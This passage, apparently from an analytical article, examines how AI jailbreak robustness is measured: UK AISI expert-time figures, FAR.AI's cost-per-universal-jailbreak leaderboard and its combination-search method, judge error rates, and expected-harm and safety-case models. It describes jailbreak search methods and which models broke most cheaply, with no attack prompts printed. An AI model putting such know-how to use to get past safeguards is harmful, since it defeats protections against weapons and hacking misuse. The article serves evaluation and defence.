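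The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the result as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between "model generations", which sounds like a comparison of a model with its successor, or even a general trend. The institute's report mentions only two leading systems, without naming them or saying whether the same company made both.

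### How the time varies by topic, company and access

Other comparisons from the institute give multiples nearly as large, though they do not measure change over time. The times below come from Davies's talk, and the figure for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, comes from the talk's published summary.

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
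| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | Over 40 |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| Recent models from two companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| Open-weight and closed models | – | – | 15 |

Up to about a factor of ten in the 40-fold comparison could reflect the choice of company, if the earlier model's developer had weak safeguards and the later model's had strong ones. The topic matters even more. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas, and some filters cover only that, so a person asking for other harmful help may notice no improvement. UK AISI warns that progress can look rapid or very slow depending on which systems and topics are measured.

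Open-weight models are easier to break because an attacker can cheaply remove their trained refusals and switch off any filters. The developer also can't fix a copy that someone has already downloaded.

The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much companies invest in safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to break.

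Newer figures from the institute are also in hours, but they concern hacking, so they don't show how the time for biological misuse has changed. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, as summarised by the security vendor Penligent, reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of pre-release testing, some within hours. OpenAI fixed those attacks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

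### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

In July 2026 FAR.AI published a leaderboard that ranks models by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives an average of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It reports that no universal jailbreak was found for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,200, at least 240 times the average for Grok 4.5.

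The team attacked all four models with the same toolkit, using only static attacks. To build it, they collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software that can combine them in more than 100 million valid ways. They tested 1,000 combinations chosen largely at random and 500 chosen by one experienced tester.

The team wrote 72 harmful requests for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in any one domain. To save money, the team first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and kept it only if it succeeded on at least half. It then had to pass a similar test on 24 new requests before the team tried it on the full set.

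| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by the expert | Increase in share | Average cost, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | 12-fold | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | 26-fold | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | – | Over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | – | Over $14,200 |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models and none on the other two. Grok had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini in the random search, but only 1.7 times as many when the expert chose the combinations. So a multiple between two models can depend on the attacker's skill even when both face the same attacks.

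FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok in every domain tested. The full results don't support this. A jailbreak needed to work in only one domain to count, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, so they would rank equally for a customer worried only about biological weapons.

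### What the dollar figures include

The $58 is the amount the team spent on testing Grok with random combinations, about $3,700, divided by the 63 universal jailbreaks it found. This is easy to calculate, but an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 may be variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what an attacker would spend before finding and confirming one:

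expected cost ≈ price per try × tries per candidate × candidates tested before one works × correction for near-duplicates

The imagined attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and discards it if it fails on more than half. The attacker tries each remaining candidate a total of 103 times, enough to be reasonably sure that it clears the 75% threshold. The correction raises the cost when the working jailbreaks resemble one another, because ten versions of one trick are harder to find by chance than ten unrelated tricks.

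Suppose a try costs 10 cents, 63 candidates in 1,000 work, and 20% of candidates survive the first eight tries. The attacker needs about 27 tries per candidate on average and tests about 16 candidates before one works, so the search costs $0.10 × 27 × 16, or about $43. If the working jailbreaks are so similar that the correction factor is 2, the cost doubles to $86.

By this method, a universal jailbreak for Grok costs between $102 and $206 in the four domains where the team found any, and one for Gemini costs between $307 and $581. The ranking of domains also depends on the method. Hacking was Grok's cheapest domain by average spending, at $24, but the most expensive of those four by this method, at $206.

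The headline ratio mixes the two methods, because the $58 is an average and the $14,200 is a limit from the formula. Using the formula for both gives a minimum ratio of between 69 and 139, depending on the domain, which still matches FAR.AI's description of a "more than a hundredfold" spread in some domains. The typical cost for Grok also ranged from $120 to $925 depending only on how the attacker screened candidates, although the models' ranking never changed.

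An automatic judge decided which attacks succeeded. When people checked 600 responses, they found that the judge had counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of successes. Missed successes have little effect on a ratio of two success rates, but a large one when a jailbreak must pass a fixed threshold. At that error rate, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 76%, barely enough to pass the threshold.

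In biology the judge missed 33% of successes, so a perfect jailbreak should score 67% and fail. This may partly explain why there were no universal jailbreaks for biology. It can't be the whole explanation, because ten biological jailbreaks passed on the older Grok 4.3. They probably passed because the judge misses fewer of the clear-cut answers that a strong jailbreak produces. The judge is a less likely explanation for Claude and GPT, because people read 200 responses from earlier versions of these models and, after a second review, found no real successes for the judge to miss.

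### When the search finds nothing

An unsuccessful search can show only that the cost is probably above some limit. FAR.AI calculates that limit with the rule of three. If none of *n* candidates works, an attacker would have to test at least *n*/3 on average:

lower limit on average cost = (*n* ÷ 3) × cost of testing one candidate

With 1,000 candidates, the attacker would test at least 333. The same reasoning applies to time. The participants in Anthropic's paid test spent about 4,720 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, so the average search would take at least 1,570 hours if they were all equally skilled and worked independently.

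This kind of limit depends on the evaluator's budget as well as on the model. If FAR.AI had tested 10,000 candidates instead of 1,000 and still found nothing, the limit would have risen tenfold without any change to the models. For the same reason, the leaderboard can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is safer. Breaking either one might cost $15,000 or $15 million, or might be impossible with this toolkit.

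The $14,200 may also be too high for the attacker that the formula describes. The team gives the same figure for every model and domain in which it found nothing, whether or not the attacker screens candidates first. Yet screening cut the estimated costs for Grok and Gemini 5- to 11-fold. If nearly every candidate fails the screen, the attacker needs about eight tries per candidate instead of 103, which would reduce the limit to roughly $1,100. The ratio to Grok's cost would then be at least 5 to 11, instead of 69 to 139.

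Even a correct limit applies only to the average attacker. Timm and colleagues write that an attacker "will have to spend at least" $14,200, but some will spend less. If the average cost is $14,200 and attackers test candidates in random order, about one attacker in ten will succeed for less than $1,500.

And the limit applies only to people who search in this way. The institute's experts had already found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours, although OpenAI fixed those before release. Anthropic had also fixed a cybersecurity jailbreak in Fable 5 before FAR.AI tested it, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. Both results therefore describe models that had recently been fixed in response to other people's attacks.

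*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used automated attacks covering 7,826 harmful goals, and a panel of three models checked every apparent success. Attacks that merely disguised a request almost always failed. Most of the successes came from adaptive attacks, which suggests that the models remain weakest against these. FAR.AI left adaptive attacks out because running them across so many combinations and requests would have cost too much.

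### A minimum standard instead of a comparison

FAR.AI created the leaderboard partly because companies tend to compare a new model with its predecessor. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that this shows whether the model has improved, but not whether it is secure or how it compares with rivals.

The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, so the developer could truthfully say it had eliminated them. But in the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more, and it was the cheapest of the four flagship models to break.

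FAR.AI instead proposes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must withstand a defined set of common jailbreaks, and combinations of them, when someone asks for help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI says any large developer can meet the standard with defences that rivals already use and have described publicly, such as filters on inputs and outputs, checks on the model's reasoning, and classifiers that read its internal calculations.

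A failure is more informative than a pass, because it shows that the model can be broken with known techniques that competitors already stop. A model that passes has resisted only 1,500 static combinations out of more than 100 million, and it could pass even if a jailbreak worked on 70% of requests. FAR.AI also shared the unredacted results with the companies, which should fix what it found. But if they train on those attacks, a later pass will be weaker evidence that the model resists new ones.

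Still, a government buying an AI system can use a minimum standard more easily than a multiple, because the standard doesn't depend on how bad the system's previous version was. A company that passes needs to say which version of the standard it met, because FAR.AI plans to add attacks and raise the requirements.

### Skill, sharing and automation

The time an attack takes depends on the attacker's skill and tools. In Redwood's 2022 experiment, the attackers whose time rose from 13 to 26 minutes were contractors with special tools, and the institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its expert's seven hours. A claim about effort therefore needs to specify the attacker's skill and tools, just as a claim about success rates needs to specify the attacks.

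A measure of the attacker's costs also needs to specify which costs it includes. FAR.AI's dollar figures cover the charges for using each model but not the attacker's working time or the development of the toolkit. The institute counts the expert's time but gives no figure for computing. At an assumed $200 an hour, the ten minutes it reports would cost about $33 and the seven hours about $1,400. Even the seven-hour jailbreak could therefore cost a tenth of FAR.AI's lower limit.

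Sharing a jailbreak can spare later attackers almost all of the effort, however long it took to invent, because they can copy it. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every domain tested.

A published attack can reduce the time and money needed to break a model, but developers can raise them again on models they host by fixing the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. Any estimate of the time and money an attack takes therefore needs a date.

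It would help to report the time and money needed to find a jailbreak separately from those needed to use it. A draft severity scale from Anthropic makes a similar distinction. One score reflects how easily an attacker can obtain the technique, from zero for a jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to the maximum for one that is public. Another reflects how much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. Jailbreaks of the institute's later model might be hard to find but easy to use once found.

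Expert time is a weaker measure when attackers can replace their own hours with computing. The institute's red team already uses software that sends thousands of prompts automatically, and Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the UK AISI method that beat Constitutional Classifiers, is also automated. Such a tool could cancel a 40-fold improvement without any change to the model.

Defenders also automate the search for jailbreaks. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 chip to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed dollar an hour, that is $700,000, or about 50 times FAR.AI's lower limit for the model. The institute's testers still found jailbreaks within hours. Spending more on a search doesn't guarantee that it covers what a skilled person would try.

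### Making attacks too expensive

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a theoretical reason to measure the attacker's time and money. In a 2026 paper, he proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. His proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent and sufficiently powerful system of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved.

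The proof shows that a successful prompt exists, but not how to find it or how long the search would take. A defence that is certain to fail eventually can therefore still take a lot of time and money to break. NIST quotes Vassilev as aiming for a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". He recommends constantly searching for new attacks, making continuous updates, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

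Whether a defence makes attacks too expensive depends on their final cost, not on the multiple. Raising the price of a jailbreak from $1 to $40 is a 40-fold improvement, but it would deter almost nobody. Raising it from $50,000 to $200,000 is only a fourfold improvement, but it would stop every attacker whose budget lies between those amounts. A developer therefore needs an estimate of what attackers can afford, which neither the institute's figures in hours nor FAR.AI's figures in dollars provide.

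## From a lower success rate to a lower risk of harm

Even an accurate multiple describes only how often attacks succeed. The expected harm depends on three factors:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. For one type of criminal group that attacks small businesses without help from AI, it estimates 10 groups, 200 attacks per group each year, a 6.4% chance of success per attack and about $0.8 million of damage per success. The product is about $102 million of damage a year.

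If a defence cut the chance of success tenfold and nothing else changed, expected harm would also fall tenfold. But people's reactions to a defence can change all three factors.

### How attackers and developers respond

Suppose criminals use an AI model to attempt a cyberattack 100 times a year. Each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and each success does $1 million of damage. The developer then adds safeguards that cut the chance of success to 1%.

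| What happens next | Attempts | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm | Fold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 100 | 1% | $1m | $1m | 10 |
| Attackers try five times as often | 500 | 1% | $1m | $5m | 2 |
| Four in five attackers give up | 20 | 1% | $1m | $0.2m | 50 |
| Half switch to a weaker model | 50 and 50 | 1% and 6% | $1m and $0.5m | $2m | 5 |
| The developer releases the model more widely, with more abilities | 500 | 1% | $2m | $10m | 1 |

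Attackers are likely to retry when they lose little by failing, and retries reduce the multiple, just as repeated prompt injections do in company tests. Deterrence increases it, but an evaluation that pays people to keep attacking can't measure deterrence.

Attackers may also switch models, since the price of a jailbreak can differ more than a hundredfold between them. In the table, total harm falls only fivefold because some of it moves to other models, but the developer could truthfully report a 20-fold reduction, since the harm done with its own model falls from $10 million to $0.5 million.

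The last row is the least obvious, because the defence works as advertised but expected harm doesn't fall. Safeguards often make a wider release possible. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If a company would otherwise have kept such a model private, the right baseline for the risk to the public is a world without the model, not the unprotected model. Compared with that baseline, even a well-protected release can only add misuse risk.

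Harm per success is the hardest factor to measure. An attack success rate leaves it out, since a catastrophe and a nuisance each count as one success. When Anthropic published its draft severity scale, it wrote that there was "no agreed-upon framework" for describing how serious a jailbreak is. Murray and colleagues add that rare catastrophes, which experts find hard to estimate by intuition, may account for much of the expected damage.

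### A safety case based on attackers' time

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer who wants to show that an AI assistant adds no more than a chosen amount of expected harm. The attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

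The developer first estimates the risk without the assistant. Experts judge how many attempts novices make each year, how much harm a success would do, how long novices are willing to persist, and how likely they are to succeed after a given amount of work:

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the expected harm per success. *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how many attackers spend that long. The integral is the average chance of success across all attempts.

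The developer then repeats the calculation for the assistant without safeguards. The attackers and their patience stay the same, but *p*(*t*) rises faster because the assistant saves them time.

To measure how much of that time the safeguards add back, the developer pays a red team to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. This gives a curve for each tester showing how many of their requests had been answered after each hour of effort. Account bans would interrupt the test, so the developer doesn't enforce them. Instead, it adds time to the score of any tester who would have been banned, and a separate team measures how long it takes to get round a ban.

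These results shift the unprotected curve to the right:

*p*(*t* + *E*) with safeguards = *p*(*t*) without safeguards

*E* is the time an attacker spends evading the safeguards to make the requests that would take time *t* without safeguards. The developer combines the shifted curve with how much time attackers are willing to spend, then subtracts the risk without the assistant to get the risk that the protected assistant adds.

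### When a tenfold cost changes risk twofold or a hundredfold

How long attackers are willing to persist can matter more than the safeguards. Suppose an attack takes 100 weeks without AI, 4 weeks with an unprotected assistant and 40 weeks with a protected one, because jailbreaking adds 36 weeks. For simplicity, assume that attackers succeed if and only if they persist for the time required. The table shows successes per 1,000 attempts for two invented groups of attackers.

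| | Time needed | Patient attackers | Impatient attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 weeks | 300 | 0 |
| Unprotected assistant | 4 weeks | 800 | 600 |
| Protected assistant | 40 weeks | 400 | 6 |
| Fold reduction in successes | | 2 | 100 |
| Fold reduction in successes added by AI | | 5 | 100 |

The safeguards make an attack take ten times as long for both groups. Half of the patient attackers who would have spent 4 weeks will also spend 40, so their successes halve, but only 1 in 100 of the impatient ones will, so theirs fall a hundredfold. A tenfold increase in time reduces successes tenfold only if one in ten of the attackers who would have spent the original time would also spend the longer time.

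The last two rows differ for the patient group because 300 of those attackers would have succeeded without AI. Safeguards can't stop those 300, which limits how far total risk can fall. The assistant's own contribution falls from 500 successes to 100.

A tenfold increase in jailbreaking time also lengthens the whole attempt by much less than tenfold. The UK AI Security Institute reported that the time an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to seven hours. If the rest of the project takes 160 hours and one jailbreak works throughout, that rise increases the total from about 160 hours to 167, or by 4%. If the developer instead fixes each jailbreak within a day, and the attacker needs a new one on each of 20 working days, the total rises from about 163 hours to 300, or by 84%. Both percentages would probably be higher for novices.

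Clymer and colleagues assume such repairs in their example, where the developer updates the models every 24 hours. They also simulate what happens if a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats the safeguards. With their example numbers, risk takes three months to cross the developer's threshold, because attackers still need time to carry out their projects. The developer promises to respond within one month, which leaves a margin. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this argument doesn't work for harms that take only a few requests or a few days.

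The model keeps the number of attempts fixed, so it counts attackers who give up partway but not people who never start because the safeguards discourage them. This makes the estimate cautious. But the simulation also assumes that a newly released jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak becomes well known. Clymer and colleagues call it "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". It is probably most useful because a developer who uses it has to write down a number for attackers' patience, which a claim of "tenfold harder to jailbreak" leaves out.

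### When a few attackers cause most of the harm

The safety case covers only novices. It relies on a separate claim, supported by expert judgement, that the assistant can't add significant risk by helping anyone else. If that claim is wrong, an average over all attackers can hide most of the danger.

Suppose 99% of attempts come from weak attackers who copy known jailbreaks, and 1% come from strong attackers who develop their own. A new defence cuts the weak attackers' success rate from 10% to 0.01%, and the strong attackers' rate from 50% to 25%. Out of 100,000 attempts:

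| Attackers | Attempts | Successes before | Successes after | Fold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 99,000 | 9,900 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Strong | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 2 |
| All | 100,000 | 10,400 | 260 | 40 |

The developer can correctly announce a 40-fold reduction, from 10.4% to 0.26%. But risk falls 40-fold only if every success does the same amount of harm. If strong attackers originally cause a share *s* of the harm, then

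fold reduction in harm = 1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) ÷ 1,000 + *s* ÷ 2)

If strong attackers cause 1% of the harm, the defence reduces harm about 170-fold. The reduction is 20-fold if they cause 10%, fourfold if they cause 50%, and about twofold if they cause nearly all of it.

Such a concentration is plausible for the worst outcomes, since a person who can develop a new jailbreak may also be better at using the answers. It is less plausible for common fraud, where many unskilled people can each do moderate damage. A test of attack success rates does not measure *s*.

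The average is also a poor guide to what the developer should fix next. Cutting the weak attackers' rate another tenfold, to 0.001%, would leave about 251 successes instead of 260. Halving the strong attackers' rate again would leave about 135, and would halve the harm if that group causes nearly all of it. Reporting separate rates for the two groups at least lets readers weight them by how much harm they think each group causes.

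### Adding safeguards to a model of cybercrime

Murray and colleagues approach the same problem from the other side, by estimating how much AI increases the harm from cyberattacks. They built models of nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and expressed part of the increase as two ratios:

efficacy uplift = chance of success with AI ÷ chance of success without AI

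volume uplift = number of attacks with AI ÷ number of attacks without AI

Efficacy uplift resembles an inverted fold reduction. A safeguard that denies attackers all help from AI brings both ratios back to 1 but no lower, because the attackers can still work without AI.

The published models leave out safeguards. Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers have full access to AI, since determined people can currently bypass the safeguards or use open-weight models. They suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access.

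In the ransomware example, suppose AI doubles the chance of success and increases the number of attacks by half. Expected harm then triples, from $102 million to about $307 million a year, so AI adds $205 million. If safeguards keep 90% of attackers from getting any help from AI, the added harm falls tenfold, to about $20 million, but total harm falls only 2.5-fold, to $123 million. Even perfect safeguards could reduce the total only threefold, to the original $102 million.

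A developer is responsible for the harm its model adds, so the tenfold figure is a fair measure of what its safeguards achieve. The 2.5-fold figure is the relevant one for a business that wants to know how likely it is to suffer a ransomware attack.

The uncertainty in such estimates is as large as many of the multiples that companies advertise. Nine human experts estimated the uplift for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small businesses, while a language model playing five invented experts estimated it for all nine. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's. The report advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, and its "state of the art" is the AI of October 2025. It is more useful for showing where a safeguard would enter the calculation than how much harm the safeguard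 would prevent.

### How engineers state the risk that remains

Engineers who design safety equipment often start from the risk they can tolerate and work back to the multiple they need. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when pipe pressure gets too high. For systems that act only when something goes wrong, the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) explains the standard's four safety integrity levels, each covering a tenfold range.

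| Safety integrity level | Chance of failing when needed | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The risk reduction factor is 1 divided by the chance of failure. A factor of 500 means that the safety system fails once in every 500 times it is needed. The baseline is always the same plant without the safety system, so a manufacturer can't improve the figure by comparing its system with a worse one.

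Rausand notes in *System Reliability Theory* that the required level can come from a risk assessment. If dangerous pressure builds up once a year and the operator will tolerate one accident in 500 years, the system must reduce the accident rate by a factor of at least 500, which is level 2. Anthropic has also set a required level for its own safeguards, but in words rather than as a number. Under its standard for models that might help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, safeguards must be robust to "persistent attempts to misuse" the models, but the standard doesn't specify how much expected harm may remain.

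Even with well-understood equipment, the multiple depends on the assumptions. The 61508 Association first calculates a risk reduction factor of 777 for a system with three pressure sensors and two valves. Allowing for more faults that affect several sensors at once lowers it to 717, and allowing for yearly tests that miss some hidden faults lowers it to 295. The apparent benefit of the same equipment has fallen 2.6-fold. All three results stay within level 2, which is one advantage of stating a broad band instead of an exact figure.

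Terence Tao, in *Nines of safety* (2021), proposes a unit that ordinary readers could use for any risk. Tao, a mathematician, counts the nines in the probability of avoiding a bad outcome, so 90% is one nine of safety, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. The formula also allows fractions:

nines of safety = −log₁₀(chance of the bad outcome)

Each extra nine of safety is a tenfold reduction in risk. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%, which raised safety from 0.1 nines to 1.4. The increase of 1.3 nines is equivalent to the 20-fold reduction, and the final figure of 1.4 also shows the level of safety reached.

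The number of nines depends on exposure, so it needs a stated period or number of attempts. As a rule of thumb, repeating an independent risk ten times removes one nine. A service with four nines of safety over a day has only about 1.4 nines over a year.

Nines don't measure how much harm a failure causes, however. Tao points out that people accept weather forecasts that are wrong a quarter of the time, which is 0.6 nines, but would refuse to board an aircraft with a 0.1% chance of crashing, which is three nines. A developer who reports three nines of safety against jailbreaks still has to say what a successful jailbreak could do.

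### Why attackers don't behave like faulty equipment

A test result is weaker grounds for placing an AI defence in the same bands. A filter that misses 4.4% of attacks has a risk reduction factor of about 23, which would be level 1. A valve's factor comes from failure rates recorded for similar valves, which wear out regardless of when a failure would do the most harm. The filter's 4.4% applies only to the attacks in one test, and the next attacker can choose different ones.

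Tao gives an example that shows the difference, although he uses it to explain correlated risks. In a workforce, trained workers always do a task perfectly and untrained workers always fail. If one worker in ten is untrained, choosing a worker at random gives one nine of safety, even if that worker repeats the task 100 times. But an attacker who could find out which workers were untrained would choose one of them, and safety would drop to zero nines with no change in the workforce.

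Backup systems also protect less well against an attacker than against random faults. In the 61508 Association's example, a single valve would fail to close about 0.95% of the time. Adding a second valve would cut that rate nearly 80-fold if the two failed independently, but only about ninefold under the example's assumption that 10% of faults affect both. An attacker facing two AI filters searches for an input that gets past both, so the share of failures common to both could be much larger than 10%.

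Researchers in adversarial risk analysis try to account for the opponent's choices when calculating risk. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) explains that multiplying a probability by a harm may be good enough in engineering, but when an intelligent adversary watches what the defender does, the probability depends on the defence. In the cybersecurity version of the method, described in *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019), the defender installs protections, the attacker observes them, and the attacker then picks the attack with the highest expected benefit.

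The risk of harm may not fall in proportion to the success rate, because the success rate also affects whether an attack is worth attempting. Suppose an attempt costs an attacker $5,000 and a success is worth $100,000, so an attack pays only if its chance of success is above 5%. A defence that cuts the chance from 50% to 6% reduces it more than eightfold, yet every attacker still expects a profit. An attacker who cares about money would stop if the chance then fell from 6% to 4%, although that is only a 1.5-fold reduction.

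Real defenders can't locate that threshold so exactly. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) notes that a defender usually doesn't know what opponents want, what they believe about their chances or what resources they have. The method therefore assigns probabilities to a range of possibilities for each, so the estimate of risk is also a range. Some attackers want to cause harm for its own sake, and making attacks unprofitable won't deter them.
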